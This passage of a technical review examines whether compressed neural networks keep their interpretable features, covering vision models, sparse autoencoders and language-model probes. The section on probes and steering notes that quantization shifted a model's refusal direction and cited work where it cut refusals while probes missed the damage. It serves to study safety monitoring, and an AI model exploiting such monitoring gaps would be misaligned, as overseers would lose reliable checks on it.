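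| Network compared with the pruned ResNet-50 | Share of images with a different answer |
|---|---|
| Same connections, weights reset to early values | 9.4% |
| Pruned network from another random start | 16.2% |
| Same connections, new random weights | 20.3% |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison, because those networks were about equally accurate. The networks with new random weights were over 4 points less accurate, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

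*Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) tested this more directly by adding a penalty that pushed each retrained network away from the earlier solutions. With the penalty, resetting to the original weights worked no better than starting from new random ones. Reset networks therefore seem to do well because they return to nearly the same solution. Neither study labeled units, but a network that returns to nearly the same weights will have much the same features in the same units. Frankle and Bau's networks therefore probably had less freedom after the reset than the researchers supposed.

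The pattern of zeros may also preserve features. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) pruned a ResNet-18 in eight stages, resetting the remaining weights to their random initial values after each one. Before retraining, they counted the readable units with a different labeling program. The number rose as they pruned more. None of the weights had trained values, so the increase must have come from the choice of which weights to remove. The new labels were mostly for simple concepts such as colors, so this doesn't explain how a unit could keep detecting dogs, for example.

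Comparing independently trained networks would help separate these influences, but their unit numbers first need to correspond. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. The dog-head detector may therefore be unit 17 in one network and unit 430 in another because the networks started from different random weights. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, matched the units of two networks by their activations, then applied the first network's pattern of zeros to early weights from the second.

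At 90% pruning, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, reached 71.1% accuracy with the pattern unchanged and 72.5% after Adnan and colleagues reordered its units to match. It reached 75.4% with the weights that the pattern came from. The pattern evidently suits particular units, though reordering closed only a third of the gap. Adnan and colleagues attribute much of the rest to imperfect matching, and matching improves in wider networks.

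Frankle and Bau trained three networks from different starting weights but did not report how often the labels of matched units agreed across them. An even more useful baseline would be a full-size network retrained from the same early weights, with the training images in a different order. If only about 56% of its readable units also kept their concepts, the changes in the pruned networks would come from retraining rather than the loss of weights.

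### Removing whole filters

Frankle and Bau noted that removing whole filters, and not just single weights, might produce completely different results.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, removed whole filters from AlexNet and used the result to interpret it. At each step, they removed the filter whose removal lowered accuracy least. They could remove 102 of the 256 filters in the second layer before accuracy fell from 57% to about 54%, a relative drop of 5%.

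To see what they had removed, the researchers collected the nine image patches that most strongly activated each filter and sorted the filters by eye into 30 groups with similar patches. The procedure tended to keep at least one filter from each group, and they took this as evidence that it removes duplicates. But random removal would usually have the same result. The groups averaged about eight filters, and removing 40% of filters at random would eliminate a group of eight less than 0.1% of the time. Even a group of three would survive about 94% of the time. It would be stronger evidence if the procedure left exactly one or two filters in most groups.

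Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second responded to color. Abbasi-Asl and Yu infer that shape matters more than color for recognizing objects. This inference depends on how common color filters were before any were removed, because if most filters in a layer respond to color, most of the removed ones will too.

They also ranked the image classes by how much accuracy each lost when they removed a given filter, much as other researchers later did for scene classifiers. One filter in the fifth layer responded to smooth elliptical curves, and removing it particularly affected "steel arch bridge" and "soup bowl". Another mattered most for long objects such as oboes and banjos. These examples connect what a filter detects with what the network uses it for, which dissection alone can't do. However, the three filters shown were among the most important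 in the layer, so they may not be typical.

In *Dirichlet Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Adamczewski and Park (2021) also present pruning as a way to interpret networks. They learn an importance score for each channel and show that high-scoring channels in VGG-16 contain visual cues that people can recognize. This is hard to generalize, since Morcos and colleagues found that more selective units did not tend to be more important.

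None of these filter experiments shows whether features relocate. Abbasi-Asl and Yu looked at what the filters detected in the original network and did not label the remaining filters again after pruning. The VGG-19 retraining experiments have the same limitation.

### Images that compressed networks classify differently

Compression can change a network's answers to particular images even when its readable units and average accuracy are preserved. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such images by training 30 ResNet-50 networks for each type of compression. They flagged an image if the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from that among 30 uncompressed ones. They also tested whether the change in accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differed significantly from the overall change.

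| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images flagged, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The row for 16-bit weights is a check on the others. Halving the precision from 32 bits barely changes a network, yet that row has 2,019 flagged images. Most of these were probably close calls on which any two groups of 30 networks might differ. A test at the 5% significance level should also pick out about 50 of 1,000 classes even if compression has no effect. The results for 30% pruning are therefore hard to distinguish from chance, while those for 70% and 90% clearly exceed what chance would produce.

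Among the classes whose accuracy changed significantly, the average loss was much larger than the average gain. Much of the damage from compression was therefore concentrated in a few classes, which could not be seen from the overall accuracy.

The flagged images were also difficult for the uncompressed networks, which classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 43.6% of flagged images required distinguishing between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of other images. But 20.1% of the flagged images had a wrong or inadequate label, and 59.2% showed several objects, so more than one answer could be reasonable. A changed answer to such an image doesn't necessarily mean that the network lost a feature.

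Heavy pruning also made networks more sensitive to changes in images. The accuracy of networks with 90% of their weights pruned fell about 40% further relative to unpruned networks on images with one kind of artificial noise, and about 8% further on images with changed brightness. Hooker and colleagues suggest that large networks use much of their extra capacity for unusual images. Units that lose their concepts could contribute to these failures, but the study didn't examine individual units.

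### Heat maps before and after compression

Even when the answer stays the same, a compressed network may base it on a different part of the image. Researchers study this with attribution maps, heat maps that estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes

map = max(0, Σ w_c × A_c)

where A_c is the activation map of channel c in the last convolutional layer and w_c measures how strongly the score for the predicted class responds to that channel.

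In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) compressed VGG16 networks that recognize everyday objects in photos. They used two kinds of pruning as well as distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. For images that each network classified correctly, they checked whether the point with the highest attribution score lay on the object.

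| Network | Hottest point on the object, ordinary compression | With an added training term |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG16 | 80.2% | – |
| 97% of weights pruned | 75.4% | 79.3% |
| 70% of channels pruned | 75.3% | 81.1% |
| Distilled to one-eighth of the channels | 67.3% | 79.1% |

The added term penalizes differences from the original network's maps during recovery training or distillation:

total loss = ordinary loss + β × ‖ M_new/‖M_new‖ − M_old/‖M_old‖ ‖

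M_new and M_old are the two networks' maps for the same image, and ‖M‖ is a map's overall size. Each map is divided by its size so that only its pattern counts, and β sets the penalty's strength. In the version used for the table, Park and colleagues randomly left out some channels at each step so that the new network could not learn to copy one fixed map.

In the network with 97% of its weights pruned, the term raised the similarity to the original maps from 0.790 to 0.920, where 1 means an identical pattern. In the smallest distilled network, similarity rose from 0.563 to 0.842. These gains are unsurprising because the training rewards similar Grad-CAM maps. More convincingly, three other attribution methods also located objects better in the distilled network, though still not as well as in the original. The term also improved the networks' predictions.

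These maps show where in an image the evidence lies, but not which units detect it. Suppose channel A responds to a dog's head in the original network, and channel B does so after compression with the same activation map and weight. Grad-CAM adds the channels together, so the heat map stays the same even though the feature has moved. The map can also shift when every unit keeps its feature, if later layers weigh the units differently. Park and colleagues' training term constrains only the combined map, so features can still move between channels.

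### Maps of quantized classifiers

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested whether quantization, which changes weights only slightly, also changes the maps. They used five classifiers trained for two simple tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles. They rounded the weights after training and did not retrain. Besides Grad-CAM, they used LIME, which alters an image in many random ways, records the predictions and fits a simple model of how much each part of the image contributed.

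The table gives the average correlation between each network's maps before and after quantization. A value of 1 means the two maps rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | LIME, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.831 |
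| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.715 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.748 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.593 | 0.109 |

Explanations for EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, changed the most even at 8 bits (INT8), although accuracy fell only marginally after quantization. When Rabbi and colleagues compared the top 20% of pixels in its LIME maps before and after, the overlap was 0.143, barely above the 0.11 expected from two random selections. For DenseNet161, it was 0.799. They attribute the contrast to the networks' designs, but the five networks differ in too many ways to show which design choice matters. LIME's random alterations may also add noise, so comparing two LIME runs on the same unquantized network would help interpret the low values.

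Compression can also greatly change a model's confidence without changing its answer. For one photo of a bicycle, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits, close to the 0.5 of a random guess between two classes.

Rabbi and colleagues then tested whether the maps identify regions that affect the prediction. In one test, they removed the highest-ranked parts of each image step by step. In the other, they added those parts back to a blurred copy. If a map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. EfficientNet-B0's maps had a slightly better combined score after 8-bit quantization than before. From similar results across the networks, Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantization doesn't noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. The tests can't establish that, because they score each network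 on its own maps, and two networks could both score well while relying on different regions.

Rabbi and colleagues also examined images that the original networks classified correctly and the quantized ones did not. At 8 bits, the average correlation between the original and quantized networks' Grad-CAM maps on these images was negative for every network, as low as −0.626 on the food photos. They interpret this as a shift to different visual evidence. But if each map explains the answer its own network gave, one might show the evidence for pizza, for example, and the other for steak. The maps could then be negatively correlated even if both networks detected the same features in the same places.

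## Features in pruned and quantized language models

Network dissection looks for concepts in single units, but few neurons in language models seem to have one clear meaning. Researchers therefore compare language models before and after compression using sparse autoencoders, which represent features as directions in activation space.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, often those of the residual stream at one layer. An encoder turns each activation vector x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

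z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b, and the function f turns most entries into zeros. Each position in z stands for one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. If only "place name" (strength 5) and "French" (strength 2) are active, the reconstruction x̂ is 5 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, plus b_dec. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. It usually has many more directions than x has dimensions, so that it can separate features stored in superposition.

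Standard training, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A TopK autoencoder enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero.

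The features have no labels at this point. To interpret one, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly and describe what the passages have in common, often with the help of another language model. They can test the description by checking how well it predicts which other passages activate the feature.

A dictionary can pass this test without having learned much about the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting values. Descriptions of these dictionaries' features predicted activations with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for ordinary dictionaries. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, three of four autoencoder types recovered only 7–9% of the features, though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

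### Matching features between dictionaries

Two dictionaries trained separately list their features in different orders, so researchers match features by direction. Their usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two feature vectors is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, count two features as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. A cosine of 0.7 is still far above chance, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

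The two features must also be mutual nearest neighbors. For example, if feature A1 in the first dictionary and B1 in the second are each other's nearest neighbor, with a cosine of 0.85, they match. If A2 in the first dictionary is also closest to B1, with a cosine of 0.75, it has no match because B1 is closer to A1.

"The same feature" therefore means nearly the same direction in activation space, not the same neuron. Many neurons and attention heads in earlier layers can add to one direction of the residual stream. If pruning disables some of them and others still supply the signal, the direction survives even though different components now produce it. The ResNet-50 experiment measured whether individual units kept their concepts. Finding the same feature in a compressed language model does not show this, and failing to find a match does not show that the feature moved to other units.

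### Survival after pruning

Borobia and colleagues pruned three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by setting up to 60% of their weights to zero, without recovery training. They then trained new TopK dictionaries on middle-layer activations from the original and pruned models. Each dictionary had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 64 active at a time.

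The study compared two ways of choosing which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Suppose one weight is 0.5 with inputs of about 1, and another is 0.1 with inputs of about 20. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, while Wanda would start with the 0.5 weight, because its product is 0.5 and the other's is 2.

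The table gives the share of the original model's features that have a match in the pruned model's dictionary. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Pruning | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 64 | 822 | 66.9% |
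| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 64 | 333 | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 64 | 34,020 | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 410 | 489 | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 51.1% |

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in every comparison. The largest gap, in Gemma 2, is hard to interpret because magnitude pruning also damaged that model's predictions much more. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently gave better perplexity too, but in their own figures for Gemma 3, magnitude pruning gave better perplexity at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity.

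Several of these models hardly work. Magnitude pruning at 50% raised Gemma 3's perplexity above a million, when guessing evenly among its tokens would give a perplexity of roughly 262,000. The original Gemma 2's perplexity of 410 is also suspiciously high, which Borobia and colleagues think may be partly because they gave it only 256 tokens of text at a time. Llama pruned with Wanda is the most useful case because it still predicts text reasonably well.

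The paper sorts the original model's features into fifths by how often each was active. The result it emphasizes most is that rare features survived better than frequent ones.

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth matched | Most frequent fifth matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
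| Llama 3.2, magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 comparisons, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry generic information and depend on weights that many features share, while rare features use more specialized weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt all at once.

### A shared start could produce the matches

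Random variation in dictionary training could be a simpler explanation, and it would undermine much of this result. Borobia and colleagues also trained several dictionaries on the same model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, normally including the starting weights. Only 1.1–3.9% of features matched between these dictionaries.

Magnitude pruning damaged a Llama model so badly that its perplexity rose to 2,583, yet its dictionary matched 51.1% of the original model's features. That is a higher match than when the original was compared with itself. A barely functional model can't plausibly be that similar to the original, so the dictionaries must share something that doesn't come from the models.

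Borobia and colleagues treat the match between dictionaries trained with different seeds as a noise level and note that feature survival at low sparsity is 18 to 29 times higher. The comparison would be fair if the original and pruned models' dictionaries also had different seeds, but they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models. A shared seed would normally give both dictionaries the same starting weights, though they don't state whether it did here.

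Starting both dictionaries from the same weights could make their features match in two ways. There may be many equally good ways to divide a model's activations into features, and the shared start could lead both dictionaries to the same one. In that case, the matches would still reflect real similarities between the models. Alternatively, many features may match only because training barely changed them.

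Rare features would be the most likely to match just because their two copies started out identical. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature is normally trained only on tokens where it is among the k most active. With the batches of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens that Borobia and colleagues used, a feature active on one token in 100,000 would be trained by only about 2–4% of batches. If two identical copies of a feature each drift in an unrelated direction until their cosine with the starting point is 0.85, their cosine with each other is about 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which still counts as a match. Features could therefore appear to survive even if the two models had nothing in common.

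Korznikov and colleagues observed something similar in their own dictionaries, where the reconstruction error leveled off early while the directions stayed near their random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, compared with 1.5 million in the pruning study. Even under a stricter test, 42% of features matched across two seeds for a small Pythia model, and 30% matched for Llama 3 8B. Longer training increased the agreement, so too little training data may partly explain the very low agreement in the pruning study.

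Paulo and Belrose also compared one dictionary with eight others trained from different seeds. The most frequent features tended to have counterparts in all eight and the rarest in none, although the relationship was not uniform in between. This is roughly the opposite of the pruning result. If dictionaries found rare features reliably, those features should match across seeds.

Another team had earlier matched features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose later learned that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

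To test whether a shared starting point inflated the survival rates, Borobia and colleagues could train the pruned models' dictionaries from a new seed or measure how far each feature moved from its starting direction. Until they do, the difference between Wanda and magnitude pruning is more credible than the survival rates, because a shared starting point would inflate the rates for both methods.

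### Are surviving features more important?

Borobia and colleagues tested whether pruning spares the features that a model relies on most by comparing the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the poorest. For each feature, they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, leaving that feature out, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed.

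In the original Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. Across six comparisons in three models, the two groups never differed by more than 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that surviving features are no more causally important than lost ones.

The near-perfect agreement probably comes from reconstruction error. Gemma 3's dictionary fails to account for 37% of the variance in the activations, so inserting its reconstruction changes the prediction even when no feature is left out. The average feature is active on 64 of every 9,216 tokens (0.7%), and leaving out an inactive feature changes nothing further. Both scores may therefore consist mostly of the same error. Isolating a feature's own effect would require subtracting the change caused by the complete reconstruction. Without that step, the experiment is weak evidence that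 the two groups are equally important.

### Quantization measured with one fixed dictionary

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, avoids the problem of matching two dictionaries by using only one. Duan ran the original and quantized versions of a model on the same text and passed both sets of activations through a public dictionary trained on the original. Each feature's score is the correlation between its activations in the two models:

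- Above 0.9, the feature survived.
- From 0.5 to 0.9, it degraded.
- Below 0.5, it was damaged.

If compression only adds unrelated noise to a feature, a correlation of 0.9 means that the noise's standard deviation is about half the signal's. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1.7 times the signal's. A degraded feature is therefore noisier but still recognizable. Duan counted only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 7,144 of the 16,384 in the dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. As a check, Duan compared the original model with itself and got a perfect score.

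Duan quantized the weights by simple rounding.

| Bits per weight | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Degraded | Damaged | Perplexity change | Pythia-70M: survived | Perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
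| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its active features degraded. Someone who checked only perplexity would miss this damage. The improvement appeared in all five text samples Duan checked, and also on longer passages. On the longer passages, perplexity improved by 3.5% even at 6 bits, where nearly half of the features had degraded.

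However, Gemma's perplexity was strangely high even before rounding. It was 459 in the main test and still 46 with the longer passages. Pythia-70M, about a thirtieth of Gemma's size, had a perplexity of 68 with blocks of text somewhat longer than those in Gemma's main test. Rounding may have improved Gemma's predictions only because something about the test made the original model perform badly. In Pythia, perplexity worsened at every bit width, but a 2.3% increase accompanied degradation in 13.7% of the features, so a small change in perplexity can occur alongside a larger change in the features.

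The survival rates also depend on the choice of threshold and layer. For Pythia at 6 bits, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raises survival from 62% to 80%. The layer matters even more. Duan made the main measurements at layer 4, but at layer 2 almost every feature survived at 6 bits. Errors probably accumulate as each layer works on the slightly altered output of the layers before it.

### The same features are vulnerable to pruning

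Duan then compared 6-bit quantization with magnitude pruning, removing enough weights to raise perplexity by a similar amount (17.5% of the weights in Pythia and about 16% in Gemma). The two methods harmed almost the same features. In Gemma, 48.7% of features failed to survive quantization and 61.4% failed to survive pruning. The number of features in both groups divided by the number in either was 0.79, about the maximum possible for groups of these sizes (48.7/61.4 = 0.79). Pruning therefore degraded practically every feature that quantization did.

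Duan argues that a feature survives compression when its signal is strong enough to remain distinct from the noise that compression adds. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. If survival depended mainly on whether a method happened to alter a few crucial weights, two different methods should overlap less in the features they harm than they do. Duan's explanation suits small changes spread over many weights, as in both of the treatments Duan tested. Removing whole neurons or heads could produce a different pattern.

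Frequent features were also more vulnerable than rarer ones under both methods. Because there was only one dictionary, a shared starting point can't explain this, so the pattern Borobia and colleagues found may be partly real. But Duan excluded the rarest features, which are the most likely to match just because training barely moved them. Duan's score may also favor rare features with high peaks, because a few strong activations can keep a correlation high despite noise on many other tokens.

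### Reusing a dictionary on a compressed model

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse one after compressing the model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that a dictionary trained on the original model can interpret the compressed one only slightly worse than a new dictionary can. Pruning the old dictionary worked about as well as training a new one on the pruned model.

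Borobia and colleagues also recommend reusing dictionaries after pruning with Wanda. In Gemma 3, an official dictionary left 1.1% of the activation variance unexplained in the original model and 2.4% after Wanda removed half of the weights. But the pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, which made it nearly useless. Because a dictionary can reconstruct the activations of such a model very well, reconstruction is a poor test of whether the dictionary's features still mean the same thing.

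Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested whether the features could still be used for interventions. They removed half the weights from four models and applied existing dictionaries unchanged. Besides magnitude pruning and Wanda, they used SparseGPT, which also takes into account how inputs vary together. The table gives average results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. Higher scores are better.

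| Test | Original model | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Removing features breaks an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Removing a concept's features affects only that concept | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

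After magnitude pruning, the first score fell by less than 3%, the second by more than half, and the third by almost four-fifths. Anyone who checked only the first score would conclude that the dictionary still worked.

Gupte and colleagues explain the advantage of Wanda with a quantity they call perturbation energy, the average squared change in a layer's output:

ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖²

Here x is the layer's input and ΔW is the change in its weights. Magnitude pruning keeps ΔW small but ignores x, so it may remove a small weight with a large input. Wanda accounts for the size of each input, and SparseGPT comes closest to minimizing ε². SparseGPT should therefore preserve features best, but Wanda did better in most of Gupte and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B. The middle layers also degraded most on average, even though ε² was lowest there. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to changes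 passed on from earlier layers, which their theory doesn't yet cover.

### Probes and steering directions

Many interpretability tools use a single direction instead of a whole dictionary. A probe measures activations along a direction to detect something, such as a harmful request. Steering adds or removes a direction to change the model's behavior. A common example is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

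Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that a high cosine between the original and quantized models' directions means little by itself. Researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of prompts, so even two estimates from the same model differ. If they split the prompts in half and estimate the direction from each half, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

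Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread within each group. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, d was 1,536 and ρ was about 61 at the layer with the clearest separation. With 89 prompts of each kind, κ is about 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982.

The cosine between the original and quantized refusal directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits, so Varshney detected no movement, but it was 0.965 at 4 bits. Refusal directions computed from two halves of the prompts within the 4-bit model had an average cosine of 0.980, with a spread of 0.005, so the drop came from a rotation of the direction rather than sampling noise. The rotation is only about 15 degrees, so the old direction might still work for steering. Varshney tested this but withheld the results because nobody had checked the automatic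 measure of refusal against human judgment.

A probe can also fail while its direction remains useful. If quantization adds the same amount to every score, the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as before, but the old cutoff is in the wrong place. In an artificial example, Varshney found that such a shift reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0% without changing the ranking. Choosing a new cutoff recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the loss when the signal had weakened relative to the noise.

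Compression can change a model's behavior even when a probe still works. Varshney cites a study by Sahil Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantization reduced refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of the models' output stayed about the same. Probes were poor at detecting this damage.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) finds that quantization can substantially reduce small language models' ability to define rare words. It proposes that a model can still use a single blurred feature, but that a precise definition requires many features at once. If a definition needed ten features and each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would work together only about 60% of the time. The study didn't examine the models' features, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

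### When reuse is justified

Reusing a dictionary is easiest to justify at 8 bits, where at least 98% of the active features survived in both of Duan's models. At 6 or 7 bits, researchers should check the features they need, because an average over thousands of features can hide the loss of an important one. At 4 bits, most features had changed too much for researchers to assume that the old descriptions still apply. These thresholds come from simple rounding in two models, and better quantization methods may do less damage. Reuse is easier to justify after pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT than after magnitude pruning.

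Researchers can check a compressed model with fairly little work. They run it and the original on the same text and see whether the activations of each feature they need have shifted or weakened. If they intend to steer the model or remove features, they also need to repeat the intervention on the compressed model.

If the old dictionary fails these checks, a new one may not restore the old list of features, since even two dictionaries for the same model can differ greatly. Researchers would have to interpret the new dictionary's features again. The old dictionary, however, can't identify a feature that exists only in the compressed model. Gupte and colleagues suggest studying such differences with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models together. This removes the need to match two separate dictionaries but requires new training for every pair of models.

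## Face and object units after damage, and the comparison with brains

Retraining restored VGG-19's accuracy but did not show where the lost features had gone. Miao and Dobs (2025) came closer to finding out in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*. They disabled the filters that a network needed most for recognizing faces, retrained it and tested whether it depended on the same filters again. They also wanted to learn about the brain, which has specialized areas that support face recognition. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a function can move to a new area after damage.

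### Disabling face and object filters

The network was a VGG-16, which is slightly smaller than VGG-19. It had learned to identify 1,714 people from their faces and, at the same time, to sort photos of objects into 423 categories. For each task, Miao and Dobs selected the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer (about 102 of 512) whose removal lowered accuracy most.

Removing the face filters cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, a loss of 62.1 points (the paper prints the difference as 59.8). Removing the object filters cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. The losses are large partly because Miao and Dobs chose the filters by how much damage their removal does. Without its face filters, and before any retraining, the network still identified faces about 500 times as often as chance, which is about 0.06% for 1,714 people. The other 80% of the layer evidently already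 carried a good deal of information about faces.

Miao and Dobs then retrained the network on one task or both. In some runs they disabled the filters only at the start of retraining, so that the filters could recover. In others they kept the filters disabled throughout.

Accuracy on faces returned to its original level or rose above it whenever retraining included faces. Even a network that had permanently lost both its face and object filters recovered fully. Accuracy fell only on a task that retraining left out. The gains above the original level may simply come from more training, since Miao and Dobs report no undamaged network given the same extra training.

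The researchers tested whether the old filters had regained their roles by removing them again after retraining and comparing the loss with the original loss.

| Filters disabled | Retrained on | Effect of a removal after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Face or object filters, at the start only | The matching task | Object filters: about the original loss. Face filters: a smaller loss |
| Both sets, at the start only | Both tasks | Object filters: about the original loss. Face filters: closer to the original loss than after single-task retraining |
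| One set, throughout | Both tasks | Removing the other set hurts its own task about as much as originally |

The network therefore largely reused its object filters when they could recover, and it reused its face filters more when the two tasks competed. Miao and Dobs suggest that object recognition is harder, so reusing the old filters is the fastest way to relearn it, while an easier, single task leaves room for other solutions. That is a reasonable guess, but faces and objects differ in many ways besides difficulty. Whether a disabled filter can recover also depends on how the experimenter disables it.

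Miao and Dobs infer from the last row that a network without face filters does not recruit its object filters for faces. The measurement doesn't quite support this, because it shows only that the network still relies on those filters for objects, and one filter can serve both tasks. A direct test would be to remove the object filters from the retrained network and measure its accuracy on faces.

Miao and Dobs acknowledge a larger gap: they did not identify the units that became selective for faces after retraining. The network may have built new face filters, or it may have spread the information over many units. So when the face filters stay disabled, the first condition for relocation holds, but the other two remain untested. As with VGG-19, some of the recovery may also come from later layers and involve no new features.

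### What a pattern of deficits can prove

Neuroscientists call it a dissociation when damage impairs one ability and spares another, as in a patient who can no longer recognize faces but can still name objects. Damage to a system that handles both faces and objects can produce this pattern, so a dissociation does not prove that the patient has lost a system dedicated to faces. Suppose a single system has 100 interchangeable units, and recognizing faces takes 80 working units while recognizing objects takes 40. Damage that leaves 60 units working abolishes face recognition and spares object recognition, even though no unit specializes in either.

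A double dissociation rules out this explanation. It requires a second patient with the opposite pattern, who recognizes faces but not objects. Damage to the shared system could not produce that pattern, because any damage severe enough to abolish object recognition would also abolish face recognition.

Artificial networks can show similar patterns. The Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* describes a network in which silencing face-selective units impaired the recognition of dog breeds and other categories that depend on facial features, while silencing scene-selective units impaired the recognition of places and large objects. The name "face unit" is somewhat misleading, since the network also relies on these units to recognize categories other than human faces.

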